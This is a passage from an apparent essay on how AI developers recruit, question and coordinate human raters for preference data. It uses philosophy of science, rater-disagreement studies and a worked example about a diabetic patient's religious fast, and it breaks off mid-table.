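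Raters may also hold back their own views. Denton and colleagues report that crowdworkers often see the people who commission the work as better informed, so they try to guess what those people want and don't raise doubts. They have good reason to be careful, since 94% of crowdworkers in one survey that Denton and colleagues cite had had work rejected or gone unpaid. A developer can therefore recruit people for knowledge it lacks and still get the answers they think it wants.

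A safer filter uses items whose answers don't depend on a vote, such as a reply that contradicts itself, or the same pair of replies shown twice in a different order. A rater who fails these is careless, whatever they believe. If a rater passes them but still disagrees with most of the pool, the developer should ask for a reason before acting. If the disagreements cluster on one topic, the rater may have the kind of perspective the developer was looking for.

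### Repugnant perspectives

Longino says that dissenting voices "must be cultivated", not merely tolerated. In *Is Longino's Conception of Objectivity Feminist?*, Hicks (2011) raises an objection, credited to fellow student Natalia Baeza, that the argument for diversity doesn't specify which perspectives are good. If science needs feminists to expose sexist assumptions, it seems to need sexists, and even Nazis, to expose feminist ones. By the same reasoning, a pool that labels racist abuse would have to recruit racists.

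Levisohn (2001), in *Inclusion and Objectivity*, had raised a related objection, using the example of scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS. He argued that if objectivity depends on inclusion, mainstream researchers become less objective when they exclude these dissidents, even if the dissidents are plainly wrong. Tempered equality addresses much of this objection, because dissidents who ignore the evidence against them can lose their standing, and those who exclude them need not claim to be infallible.

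Many philosophers, including Heather Douglas, answer Hicks by arguing that people with a fixed ideology can't keep responding to criticism for long, and that once this becomes clear, others may ignore them. Hicks (2023) objects that a bigot who debates politely and revises technical details would still qualify as responsive. They point to behaviour genetics, where researchers answered some technical criticisms of work on race and intelligence and adopted new methods, but deflected criticism of its values. Refusing to reconsider a view also isn't always a fault. Someone is no worse an inquirer for refusing to treat women's right to run their own lives as an open question.

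Another reply is that racists can't sincerely accept a norm of equality, so Longino's conditions already exclude them. Hicks objects that this would also exclude standpoint theorists, since they think some standpoints are better than others. That doesn't seem to follow for Wylie's version of standpoint theory, which claims an advantage only on particular subjects, requires evidence for it, and holds that outsiders can acquire the understanding it comes from. A racist discounts what people say because of their race, whatever the subject or the evidence.

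The reply depends on what "equality" means. In *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, Hicks distinguishes formal equality, which gives everyone the same chance to take part, from relational equality, which opposes social hierarchies between people. Formal equality lets the racist take part. Kristina Rolin reads Longino as requiring relational equality, which excludes the racist because racism denies people intellectual authority on account of their identity. Hicks agrees that this reading solves the problem, but notes that the account is then no longer neutral between values, because relational equality is a contested political value. Kirstin Borgerson instead accepts that bigots may express their views and have them considered.

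Hicks argues that racist views are odious, which is reason enough to marginalise them whether or not their holders listen to criticism, and that citing closed-mindedness as the reason misdescribes what is wrong with these views. Marginalising them need not mean banning them. Hicks proposes that the more harm research is likely to do, the higher the burden of proof it should meet before anyone funds, publishes or honours it.

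The problem is somewhat easier with a rating pool, because a developer can separate what racists know from what they want. Racists may recognise coded insults that other raters miss, but people who study extremist groups or have left them recognise these insults too. Racists may also claim that the guidelines count some harmless remark as abuse. The developer can consider that objection on its merits without letting the person who makes it label data or join discussions with raters they despise.

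Hicks's point about reasons applies here too. If a company excludes people because it finds their views intolerable, it should say so in its recruitment policy, so that others can dispute where it draws the line. It should not rely on an agreement filter, which would remove both the racist and the man whose father fasts because it has no information about why a rater dissents.

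## Bringing raters' unstated assumptions into view

A developer that has recruited raters with different knowledge still has to find out what each of them took for granted. Labels alone are not much help, because raters can give the same label for different reasons. One rater may choose the advice not to fast because he is sure the person will follow it. Another may choose it because the doses in the plan look wrong, and a third because she believes no chatbot should hand out doses.

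The difference matters when the question changes. If the user adds "I'm going to fast whatever my doctor says", only the first rater has a reason to switch to the plan.

Researchers have tried several ways to elicit such beliefs from individual raters. The table shows what each method might have elicited from one of the two raters who advised against fasting.

| Method | What the rater might give | What stays hidden |
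|---|---|---|
| Free-text reason | "They're exempt, so they can skip it" | Anything that seemed too obvious to write |
| Fixed list of reasons | "Less harmful" | Why the rater thinks so |
| Marking the decisive words | "you are exempt" | What the rater inferred from those words |
| Questions about the rater's own position | "I've never fasted" | Whether that affected this judgment |
| Tracking how the rater reads | Stopped halfway through the plan | What the rater believed |

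### Comments on images

The simplest method is to give raters a box for comments. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), Wang, Díaz and colleagues analysed what 637 raters wrote about 1,000 AI-generated images, apparently the same raters and images as in the DIVE dataset. Raters scored each image for harm, ticked reasons such as "violent" or "stereotype", and left a total of 5,372 optional comments.

For an image made from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", raters ticked "violent" 28 times and "not harmful" four times. In the comments, one rater wrote that without the explanation people would think the paint was blood, and another pointed out that the description said it was paint. The label therefore depended partly on whether viewers would see the prompt, which nobody could have learned from the ticks alone.

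Other comments exposed assumptions in the task. Its designers asked raters to judge the image, but many judged the prompt too ("The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is"). The instructions also didn't mention image quality. One rater took a distorted face as a sign of pain, while another, looking at a different image, dismissed the distortion as harmless. Using GPT-4o as a classifier, Wang and colleagues found moral language in 24% of the comments and none in the instructions, so raters were applying moral standards that the guidelines had not supplied.

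The word "harmful" also leaves room for unstated assumptions, because it doesn't specify who might be harmed. Raters scored harm to themselves and harm to other people separately, on a scale from 0 to 4. On average, White raters scored harm to others 0.34 points higher than harm to themselves, and Black raters scored it 0.14 points higher. This fits the DIVE finding that the two groups differ less when they judge for other people. A developer who asked only "how harmful is this?" would not know whether each rater had judged harm to themselves or to others. Raters also agreed more about harm to others (0.658, where 1 is full agreement) than about harm to themselves (0.568), although one sentence in the paper states the reverse.

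The researchers wondered whether women and non-White raters distinguished less between themselves and others because the images more often depicted people like them. They removed 350 sexual or gender-related images from the comparison between women and men, and 200 images about race or nationality from the comparison between White and non-White raters. The differences hardly changed, which counts against at least the simplest version of this explanation. The result also shows why plausible explanations of raters' reasoning should be tested.

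Optional comments also come mostly from people who like commenting. A third of the raters left none, and the 90 raters who left more than 20 each wrote at least 35% of all comments. Requiring a reason for every label would spread the comments more evenly, but it takes time and would probably produce many comments that only restate the label, such as "B is better".

### Checklists and reading traces

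A fixed list of reasons is faster and gives every rater the same options. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared pairs of chatbot replies, with three raters per pair. After each choice, raters picked a reason: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other. Agreement on which reply to choose was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25.

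A list like this would help explain disagreement if raters who shared a reason tended to choose the same reply. The researchers found no statistically significant association between reasons and agreement (p = 0.055). They also seem to have tested a slightly different question, whether agreement rates differ across the five reasons. Their test has four degrees of freedom, which fits that question, whereas comparing pairs of raters who shared a reason with pairs who didn't would have only one. It is therefore still unclear whether raters who share a reason tend to agree.

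A weak link wouldn't be surprising, because raters can tick the same reason and still disagree. All three raters on the fasting panel could tick "less harmful", two because they think fasting is dangerous and the third because they think fasting without instructions is even more dangerous. The list would record the criterion they applied but not the beliefs that led them to opposite answers. A developer who wants to use a list should base its options on the free-text reasons that earlier raters gave.

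The same study tracked how people read by blurring the text and having raters move the mouse over it to reveal a few words at a time. In 54% of trials, raters returned to something they had already read, most often to the reply they went on to choose. Raters who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two replies more often and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Raters often skipped the ends of replies, especially in replies they rejected.

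Reading traces could be useful in the fasting case. If the plan ends with the signs that mean a person has to stop fasting, a rater who never uncovered that passage may have rejected the plan for lacking a warning that it contains. But a trace can only suggest where to ask questions. If a rater lingered over the doses, the trace can't show whether they looked wrong or the rater was trying to remember what a sulfonylurea is. Reading through a small moving window is also unnatural, and some people in the pilot complained that it slowed them down.

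### Asking raters about themselves

Arzberger and colleagues went further and asked raters to work out how their own lives had shaped a judgment, a practice they call reflexive annotating. They recruited 30 crowdworkers and took them through three stages:

1. Raters stated their ethnicity, gender and ability.
2. They noted how each of these had helped or hindered them, for example at work or in education.
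3. They rated the fairness of two texts, a job advertisement for a secretary and an advertisement for a beauty product. Then they went back, highlighted the passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each with the parts of their identity that had influenced them, and gave a short explanation.

The task covered two texts and took 32 minutes on average. At £9 an hour, that cost almost £5 per rater. Five raters gave one-hour interviews afterwards.

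Some raters' reflections departed from their first ratings. One woman described the job advertisement as "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people with perfect fluency. The researchers report other such cases, but they quote only this one and don't say how many there were. Some raters also recognised what they didn't know. One wrote that she had no first-hand understanding of disability and tended to overlook disabled people's needs. A developer could use remarks like hers to decide which items to send to someone else.

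Highlighting was less informative without an explanation. One rater marked the word "exclusive" in the beauty advertisement and wrote only "The use of the word exclusive", which could be praise or criticism. The phrase "the flawless fairness you truly deserve" made another rater feel good, because she was unhappy with her skin, while a third took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough. The identity tags could also mislead. One rater tagged her comment "gender", though her objection was that people on low incomes might feel excluded.

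People are most likely to leave out what seems obvious to them, and those are often the assumptions a developer most needs to find. This is a problem for any method that relies on stated reasons. One rater wrote that the job advertisement considered women's input, but not whether she approved. When an interviewer asked a follow-up question, she explained, "I just didn't write that it's a good thing", because she thought anyone could see that it was.

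Some raters also found the questions emotionally difficult. One man was upset to remember how he had tried to fit in as a child, and a White woman felt guilty about her advantages. Another woman was uncomfortable until the researchers reassured her that Prolific would not share her data. Some raters wrote almost nothing, or something unrelated to fairness. The researchers interpret these answers as a decision to hold back, which is plausible, but carelessness or confusion could produce the same answers.

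The study had no control group, so it can't show that reflecting on identity changed anyone's judgment. The woman who reconsidered the job advertisement had also been told to re-read it and highlight unfair passages, which might have been enough to change her mind. The study also can't show that the later judgments were better, or that raters would have mentioned gender if nobody had just asked them about it. A stronger study would randomly assign some raters to re-read and highlight without answering the questions about identity. If 5% of them changed their minds, compared with 15% of those who answered the questions, the study would need about 140 raters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

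For a factual question, asking raters about their experience of fasting with diabetes, as in the pilot, is probably better than asking about their identity, and it is less intrusive.

### One rubric, three psychiatrists

Raters with the same training and the same rubric can still rely on different assumptions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session in which they practised together and discussed their differences, the psychiatrists scored the replies on eight qualities from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist.

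Agreement among the psychiatrists was poor on every quality. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variance in a single rating comes from real differences between replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists differed most over replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least over those about ADHD.

Agreement was lowest for "boundaries", with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203. This category measured how clearly a reply explained the chatbot's limits and when to seek professional help. Alpha falls below zero when raters disagree more than pairs of scores drawn at random from the pool. If one rater always gave 4 and another always gave 2, their scores would never match, while random pairs would match half the time, and alpha would be close to −1. The actual scores came close to this pattern. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2.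 Rater A gave 170 replies a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2.

The reasons emerged in the interviews. Rater C gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three psychiatrists worked from different clinical frameworks: A put avoiding harm first, B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and C emphasised cultural context. The researchers think no amount of calibration would remove such differences.

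That conclusion seems too strong for the boundaries scores, because the rubric had a gap. It defined a 2 as a reply that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as one that clearly stated the chatbot's role and recommended professional care where needed. A reply that recommended a doctor but never mentioned being an AI met half of each definition. C apparently gave more weight to the missing disclaimer, and A gave more to the referral. Their disagreement about what a chatbot should do for its users may be deep, but separate questions about the disclaimer and the referral would at least have revealed it before the interviews.

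The evidence on frameworks has other weaknesses. The paper contrasts frameworks with demographic explanations, but it can't rule those explanations out because it doesn't report the psychiatrists' age, gender or ethnicity. With only one psychiatrist per framework, it also can't separate the effect of the framework from that of the person. And it treats C's high harm scores, which averaged 4.73 for severity, as a sign that C saw more danger, although a 5 in the rubric means no foreseeable harm. By that rubric, C was the most lenient of the three about harm and the strictest about boundaries and empathy.

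The recommendation that experts declare their framework before they start rating is still good, because they then can't adapt it to fit their scores. But the declaration may influence the ratings, so a cautious developer could ask half the experts beforehand and half afterwards. In the fasting case, the developer might ask whether a clinician should help a high-risk patient who is determined to fast. The patients the experts imagine matter too. Rater B remarked that raters have to picture who will receive a reply, and "I might imagine a different person than you do".

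### Assumptions in the instructions

Designers pass on assumptions too, especially through the examples in their guidelines. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied this in 14 language understanding benchmarks with questions written by crowdworkers. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions followed a single pattern, such as starting with "How long", and so did about 61% of the questions the workers wrote. In two benchmarks, the pattern was much rarer in questions collected without examples than in those collected with them.

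Those workers were writing questions, and copying an example is easier when writing than when rating. Later work suggests that instructions also affect judgments. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) describes earlier research on labelling arguments, in which the size of the differences between social groups depended heavily on which guidelines raters followed. If so, a group difference in a pilot may partly reflect the guidelines.

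*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a small test of whether the wording of items affects ratings. Fifteen people scored two pairs of prompts for harm, and the prompts in each pair meant the same thing in different words. The average score shifted significantly for one pair but not for the other. Two of the fifteen people shifted their scores by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. This is only a hint that wording matters, because the sample was small and no identical prompt was shown twice to measure ordinary inconsistency.

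Raters might agree about the fasting case because they had all read the same example. Suppose the guidelines include one medical example, in which a user with chest pain asks about exercise and the better reply tells them to stop and see a doctor. Raters could reasonably infer that the more cautious medical reply is always better, and apply that rule to fasting. The developer can check for this by leaving the example out for a random half of the pilot raters.

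### Are the reasons real?

A serious objection to asking raters why they chose something is that they may not know. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Participants preferred the pair on the far right by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position, and they cited differences in quality that did not exist.

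In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested something similar on preference ratings. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. For four of the pairs, the screen that asked for their reason showed the reply they had rejected, labelled as their choice. Raters failed to object 91% of the time, and many defended the reply they had rejected. One rater chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

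The figure measures how often people objected to the swaps, not how often they noticed them. Forty percent of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the trick afterwards without having objected once. Some of the reasons people gave fitted their original choice rather than the reply on the screen. The raters could no longer see both replies, and they had little reason to care about either. A developer can avoid part of the problem by keeping both replies visible, or by asking raters to name the deciding consideration before they choose a label.

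Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose between options that differed in several ways, such as homes or films, and then describe how they had decided. They compared each description with a computational model of the person's choices. Over five studies, the descriptions were often highly accurate, more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Accuracy varied a lot between individuals, however, so stated reasons are useful but still need checking.

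How much the objection matters depends on how the developer plans to use raters' reasons. The kind of criticism Longino describes doesn't require the reason to have caused the label. If a rater writes that the patient can simply skip the fast, others can check that claim against what patients do, even if the rater really chose the reply for its shorter sentences. But if the developer wants to predict how the pool will label new items, or to train a model on the reasons, it matters whether those reasons caused the labels. The best check is to see whether raters change their labels when the stated reason no longer applies.

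### Test items for the fasting case

The developer can start by showing the original pair to a pilot group and asking each person for a label and a sentence of explanation. Also asking "What would have to be different for you to choose the other reply?" should help bring out assumptions that seem too obvious to mention. Two people then sort the answers independently by the belief behind them and compare the results. At least one of them should know something about fasting with diabetes, or they may overlook the same things as the raters. Answers like "It's safer" go in a separate pile because they don't identify a belief.

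Next, the developer writes variants of the item on which the beliefs lead to different choices:

| If the rater chose the advice not to fast because... | User says they will fast anyway | A pharmacist has approved the doses | Plan leaves out the doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| the person will skip the fast if told to | Plan | Advice | Advice |
| the doses may be wrong | Advice | Plan | Plan |
| a chatbot shouldn't give doses | Advice | Advice | Plan |

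Each belief produces its own pattern of answers. A rater who holds two of them may prefer the advice every time, so one more variant should state that the user intends to fast and leave the doses out of the plan. A rater who still prefers the advice has another reason, perhaps the view that medical caution outweighs a religious duty.

The variants should be scattered among other items, since raters who see them in a row will guess their purpose. Each type needs more than one item, because people make slips. If a rater gives the answer that fits their belief 85% of the time, the majority of their answers to three similar items will fit it 94% of the time.

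Suppose 30 of 40 pilot raters choose the advice not to fast. Nine write that the person is exempt and can skip the fast, six doubt the doses, three don't want a chatbot to give doses, and twelve write only that the advice is safer. When the user says they will fast anyway, 21 of the 30 switch to the plan. Three of the 30 switch when they see the original pair again, so inconsistency might account for about three of the 21. That leaves around 18 raters whose choice depended on the person skipping the fast, twice the nine who mentioned it. The developer would then know that most of its labels for the advice apply only to users who are willing to skip the fast.

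These invented figures concern a belief that at least some raters stated. If nobody states an assumption, it won't form a group and nobody will write a variant for it. The developer should therefore ask people outside the pool, such as a pharmacist and a patient who fasts, what else the raters are taking for granted. The patient might point out that the plan is useless to someone who can't measure their blood sugar at home. A variant in which the user has no meter would then show whether any raters had thought of that.

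## Letting raters respond to one another

After the pilot, the developer knows that many raters who chose the advice not to fast had assumed the patient would skip the fast. It could simply note this, or it could also show those raters the comment from the man whose father fasts every year and ask them to judge the pair again. Ordinary rating practice keeps raters apart, but Longino's theory favours showing them the comment, because an assumption hasn't survived criticism if nobody who holds it has had to answer a critic.

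There is a good statistical reason to keep raters apart. Averaging can't remove errors that raters share, and people who hear each other's answers tend to make the same mistakes. James Surowiecki's book about crowds made independence a condition of their wisdom. *Collective Wisdom* (Farrell, 2011) quotes the science writer Ed Yong on Surowiecki, and Yong adds that people rarely make decisions in such isolation. Surowiecki's evidence includes American investment clubs. According to The New Republic, the worst performers were groups of friends who mostly agreed, while members of the best clubs saw little of each other and welcomed dissent.

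When raters can see earlier labels, they can copy one another's mistakes. Suppose 25 raters label a reply one after another, each sees the earlier labels, and each one's own reading is right 70% of the time. If the first two choose the same label, the third has more reason to trust their shared label than a contrary reading of their own, and so does everyone after that. The first two are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, the next two are in the same position as the first two were. The chance that the whole pool ends up copying a mistake is therefore 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. If the same 25 people voted privately, the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

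Economists call this an information cascade. Each rater acts sensibly, but once the copying starts, new labels add no information. The raters could avoid this by sharing what they noticed in the reply instead of their labels, since the third rater could then add an observation to the first two. So the case for independence is stronger against showing raters each other's labels than against showing them each other's reasons. *Collective Intelligence*, a paper on deliberating groups, goes further and argues that pooling individual opinions is a poor substitute for reasoning together, except in limited circumstances.

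### Dissent without discussion

The philosopher Miriam Solomon thinks a community can be rational even if its members never correct each other. In her view, called social empiricism, anything that influences a scientist's belief is a "decision vector". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of these are "cold", such as how vivid or easy to obtain the data are, and others are "hot", such as ideology. Solomon doesn't regard them as faults in themselves. A scientist who clings to a theory because it fits her own results may be unreasonable, given the evidence from elsewhere, but she keeps those results from being ignored, and any theory the whole field later accepts will have to explain them.

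Solomon judges the rationality of the community rather than of its individual members. A rational community accepts only theories that each have some empirical success no rival has, or it accepts one theory that has all the successes. The factors that influence members' choices of theory, which she calls decision vectors, must also be suitably spread among them. A community that drops a theory with a unique success is irrational, even if every member agreed to drop it. *Consensus in Science* (Solomon, 2001) argues that science has often progressed without consensus, so agreement deserves no special status as a sign of truth or rationality.

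According to Ritola's *Deliberative Democracy, the Deliberating Agent, and Critical Thinking*, Solomon worries that deliberating groups can suppress relevant data. Mill and Longino value dissent because it leads to criticism, but Solomon thinks it is valuable even if nobody discusses it, because it keeps information available.

On this view, a developer with the right mix of raters wouldn't need them to respond to one another. Some would judge the fasting question by what low blood sugar does to a patient and others by what patients do during Ramadan, and the developer would make sure that both considerations were kept. This is inexpensive and avoids cascades. But someone has to decide whether the mix is right, and a developer who shares the pool's assumptions is badly placed to do so. Balancing biases also leaves every assumption unexamined. If half the pool believes that patients obey their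 doctors and half believes that they don't, the split reveals a dispute that the surveys could help settle, but no rater has a reason to look at them.

### Discussion after the decision

Solomon's best-known case against organised deliberation comes from medicine. From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held conferences to resolve controversies about treatments. At each one, a panel acted as a jury. Its members were respected in their own fields but had no financial or career interest in the topic and did not work closely on it. They heard speakers from all sides and answered five or six set questions. By NIH's account, they released a draft on the third and last day and the final report about six weeks later, with no substantive changes in between.

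Solomon concluded that these conferences came too late. The researchers had usually agreed already, so the panel could only publicise their view and lend it authority. One example she discussed was a 1994 conference on the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* and stomach ulcers.

Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel, in *Explicating different ways of consensus making*, object that Solomon examined in detail two of the more than 157 conferences NIH had held, without showing that the two were typical. They also ask why an NIH panel in 1977 and a Danish one in 1983 reached different conclusions about breast cancer screening if the panels only announced what experts already believed. The Danish panel did not recommend general screening by mammogram, even for women over 50. Solomon has suggested that countries with different resources or values may reasonably make different recommendations, which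 would explain the difference in policy even if the panels agreed about the evidence.

Two cases can't support a claim about the whole programme, but the point about timing is useful for rating pools. Many projects already let raters talk during training, when an organiser goes through practice items and explains the official answers. Raters can learn a great deal from this, but their objections can't change answers that are already fixed. If the developer wants criticism, it should have raters discuss items before the labels are final.

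The exchange needn't end in agreement. John Beatty and Alfred Moore propose a standard called deliberative acceptance, under which members who are satisfied with the quality of a discussion openly agree to let a position stand as the group's, even if they still believe it is wrong. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel think this is too much to expect of minorities, who often aren't willing to give way. A developer can keep the useful part of the standard by asking dissenters whether anyone answered their point, without requiring them to give way.

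### Who should hear from whom

Kevin Zollman has used network models to study how much scientists should communicate. In his models, each scientist chooses between two methods, one of which is slightly better, and keeps trying whichever looks more promising. They learn from their own results and from those of the people they are connected to. Zollman compared three arrangements:

- a cycle, in which each scientist hears from two neighbours
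- a wheel, in which everyone is connected only to one person in the middle
- a complete network, in which everyone hears from everyone.

The cycle was the most likely to settle on the better method, although it took longer. In the complete network, if the better method does badly at first by chance, everyone sees those results at once and abandons it, so nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. Zollman suggests that something similar happened when ulcer researchers gave up on a bacterial explanation too early.

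Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that this result depends heavily on the model's parameters. With more scientists, or a bigger difference between the two methods, a complete network almost never settles on the wrong one.

Zollman's effect survives in small groups facing close calls, and a panel rating hard items is such a group. But the cause of the effect is mostly missing, because the scientists in his model go wrong by giving up on experiments too soon, while raters usually judge a reply on what they already know. The model fits better when raters look things up. Five people in one chat may all stop searching when somebody posts a plausible source, even though they might have found something better working alone.

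The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it isn't clear how a scientific community could choose or enforce a communication network. A rating platform can do both because it controls who sees whose comments. Fazelpour and Fleisher point out that a face-to-face discussion is normally a complete network. An exchange in which each rater reads one or two comments is much sparser and also cheaper.

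### Experiments with estimates

Several experiments have tested how learning what others think affects a crowd's accuracy. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 people answer factual questions five times each. Between rounds, some saw the average of other people's estimates, some saw every estimate, and a control group saw neither. When people saw others' estimates, their own moved closer together and they became more confident, but the crowd's collective error did not shrink.

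Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola got a more encouraging result in a 2017 study with 1,360 participants. When everyone in a network had equal influence, the group's estimate became more accurate, even as people's answers became more alike. People whose estimates were further off tended to revise them more, which moved the average towards the truth. When one central person had most of the influence, the group's error was more likely to grow.

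People in those two studies saw numbers, but in a study by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) they talked to one another. A live audience of 5,180 answered questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five that had to agree on an answer. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. The groups didn't hear each other, so an error in one could not spread to the rest.

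These results suggest that influence helps when it is spread evenly and groups stay separate, but they don't show that it would help with ratings. Estimates of a tower's height fall on both sides of the right answer, so averaging them cancels some of the error. Raters who believe that a patient can simply skip the fast are all pushed towards the same reply, so averaging their ratings wouldn't cancel the error.

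### Arguments between crowdworkers

Some studies use tasks closer to rating. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Mike Schaekermann and colleagues let crowdworkers who disagreed discuss their answers in two tasks, one about detecting sarcasm and the other about relations stated in a text. Discussion settled only some disagreements, depending partly on how much the workers had agreed at the start and on how much and how well they argued.

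A year later, Quan Ze Chen and colleagues built Cicero, a system in which pairs of workers argued in real time over several turns. It raised individual workers' accuracy on a relation task by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for an earlier system that showed people general justifications. On a task based on the word game Codenames, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

These gains are large, but they come from tasks where people can usually check the right argument against the text or the rules once they see it. A rater can't tell from a chatbot's reply whether a stranger with diabetes will fast, so a fluent arguer may do as much harm as good on an item like that.

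Live discussion also requires two workers to be available at the same time, so researchers have tried AI partners. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025), Malik Khadar and colleagues had a language model ask workers Socratic questions about their labels, using the same two kinds of task as Schaekermann. Workers considered other interpretations, and some changed their labels. Accuracy improved on the relation task, the only one with known right answers. Workers also felt more confident, but that alone is weak evidence of improvement, since Lorenz's participants gained confidence without gaining accuracy.

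An AI partner can put an objection to every rater within seconds. But it may miss objections that come from personal experience, such as having a father who fasts. If it leans towards medical caution, as the models in CCBENCH seemed to, it may press hardest on the one rater who knows better. A safer use is to have the model pass on what human raters wrote, with names and other identifying details removed.

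AI mediators can instead draft a common position for a group. In a study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2024, thousands of people in Britain discussed political questions in small groups. They preferred statements written by an AI to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The study measured agreement rather than accuracy, which is appropriate for a political question but not for a question about a dose. Fazelpour and Fleisher also criticise methods that look for positions everyone can endorse without letting people with different views argue, because such methods can end a disagreement before anyone has learned from it.

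### Workshops instead of tasks

*Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes an ambitious recent attempt at collective labelling that is hard to evaluate. The project brought together 79 activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries to label news reports about the killing of women. In the first online workshop, 50 people worked in English, Spanish or Portuguese, in groups of five to ten. They each labelled up to three articles, then discussed them. Later workshops, with 31 people in Spanish and 14 in English, used groups of three to five.

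Participants found faults that the organisers had missed. One label covered sensational language, with "passionate outburst" as an example. In Spanish the example became "crimen pasional", a phrase that people have long used to excuse such killings. Spanish speakers also asked for a label for passive voice that hides the killer's responsibility. One group found six problems in an article that the organisers had already labelled for a demonstration.

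Some participants wanted reports to give the exact place of a killing and others didn't, partly because legal practice differs between countries. The organisers gave up on one set of labels for all languages and aimed for what they call "tactical consensus", a working agreement within a narrower context. Consensus was easier to reach in Spanish, where most participants came from Latin America, than in English, where they came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that shared feminist commitments also reduced friction.

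The workshops are good evidence that discussion improves a set of labels, and they show criticism leading to changes that anyone can inspect. But they provide no evidence that discussion improved anyone's judgment of an article, because the main results don't compare individuals' labels before and after discussion, or compare participants with people who worked alone. In the first workshop, people labelled articles before they talked, so a second private round would have provided the before-and-after comparison in a few extra minutes. Participants gave an average of 4.6 out of 5 when asked whether they had gained knowledge relevant to their own work. That is a fair measure of whether the day was worthwhile for them, but not of whether what they learned was true.

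### Persuasion and conformity

A rater who changes a label after an exchange may have learned something or may have given in to pressure. Ritola describes two pressures that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein found in deliberating groups. People withhold information because they assume that earlier speakers know better, or because they fear disapproval. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people who heard a whole group misjudge the length of a line gave the same wrong answer about a third of the time. They conformed much less often when they could write their answers privately.

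A rater can reasonably follow others who reached their view from different evidence, but if the rater only copies their label, the extra vote gives the pool no new information.

The best way to separate persuasion from conformity is to vary at random what raters see before they judge an item again:

- Some see nothing new. Their changes show how often people switch for no particular reason.
- Some see how many others chose each reply. Any extra movement towards the majority is conformity.
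- Some see that one other rater chose differently, without an explanation.
- Some see the same choice with the rater's reason. The difference between this group and the previous one is the effect of the reason.

The direction in which raters change their answers can also help distinguish persuasion from conformity. Pressure to conform pushes raters towards the majority, while a good reason can move them towards a view held by only one rater.

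A few days later, the developer can give everyone a new item that depends on the same belief, this time without comments. It might be about a patient on water tablets who plans a religious fast against her doctor's advice. Raters who took the reason seriously should now consider what she is likely to do. Those who merely went along with someone should judge it much as they would have before.

### A protocol in two rounds

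The pieces fit together into a procedure that a crowdwork platform could run without putting raters in the same room, or even online at the same time:

1. Each rater labels the item alone and writes a sentence explaining why. The platform locks both.
2. The platform picks the items to reopen. These include every split panel, even if there was only one dissenter, and a random sample of unanimous ones.
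3. Each rater reads one or two reasons from people who chose the other reply. The reasons carry no names, and the platform doesn't show how many people chose each reply.
4. The rater answers the strongest point in a sentence or two. The platform sends this answer to the person who made the point, who says whether it dealt with the objection.
5. Everyone labels the item again in private. The developer keeps both rounds.

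The private first rating follows Surowiecki's advice, reported in the blog post *The Wisdom of Crowds*, to collect each person's estimate before they learn what the group thinks. Hiding names reduces the fear of disapproval, and hiding totals makes it harder to defer to the majority. The written answer in step 4 is there because of Longino. Without it, a rater could ignore the criticism and resubmit the same label without the critic knowing.

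When raters agree unanimously on an item, none of them has a dissenting reason to share. For the random sample, the developer can supply one from outside the panel, such as a comment from a pharmacist or a patient who fasts. Otherwise, raters would reconsider only the assumptions that someone in the pool already doubts.

Raters should get the same pay whether or not they change their minds, and no bonus for agreeing with anyone. They should know this before they start, because crowdworkers who fear having their work rejected can reasonably guess that being asked again means their first answer was wrong.

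### The fasting pair, before and after

Suppose the developer tries this with 200 raters, 50 in each of the four groups described above. In each group, 35 first choose the advice not to fast and 15 choose the fasting plan. Each rater in the last two groups then sees the choice of one person who disagreed. The reason shown to those who chose the advice is "My father fasts every year, whatever his doctor tells him." Those who chose the plan read "The doses might be wrong."

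| What raters saw before the second rating | Switched from advice to plan | Switched from plan to advice | Second rating (advice–plan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 2 of 35 | 1 of 15 | 34–16 |
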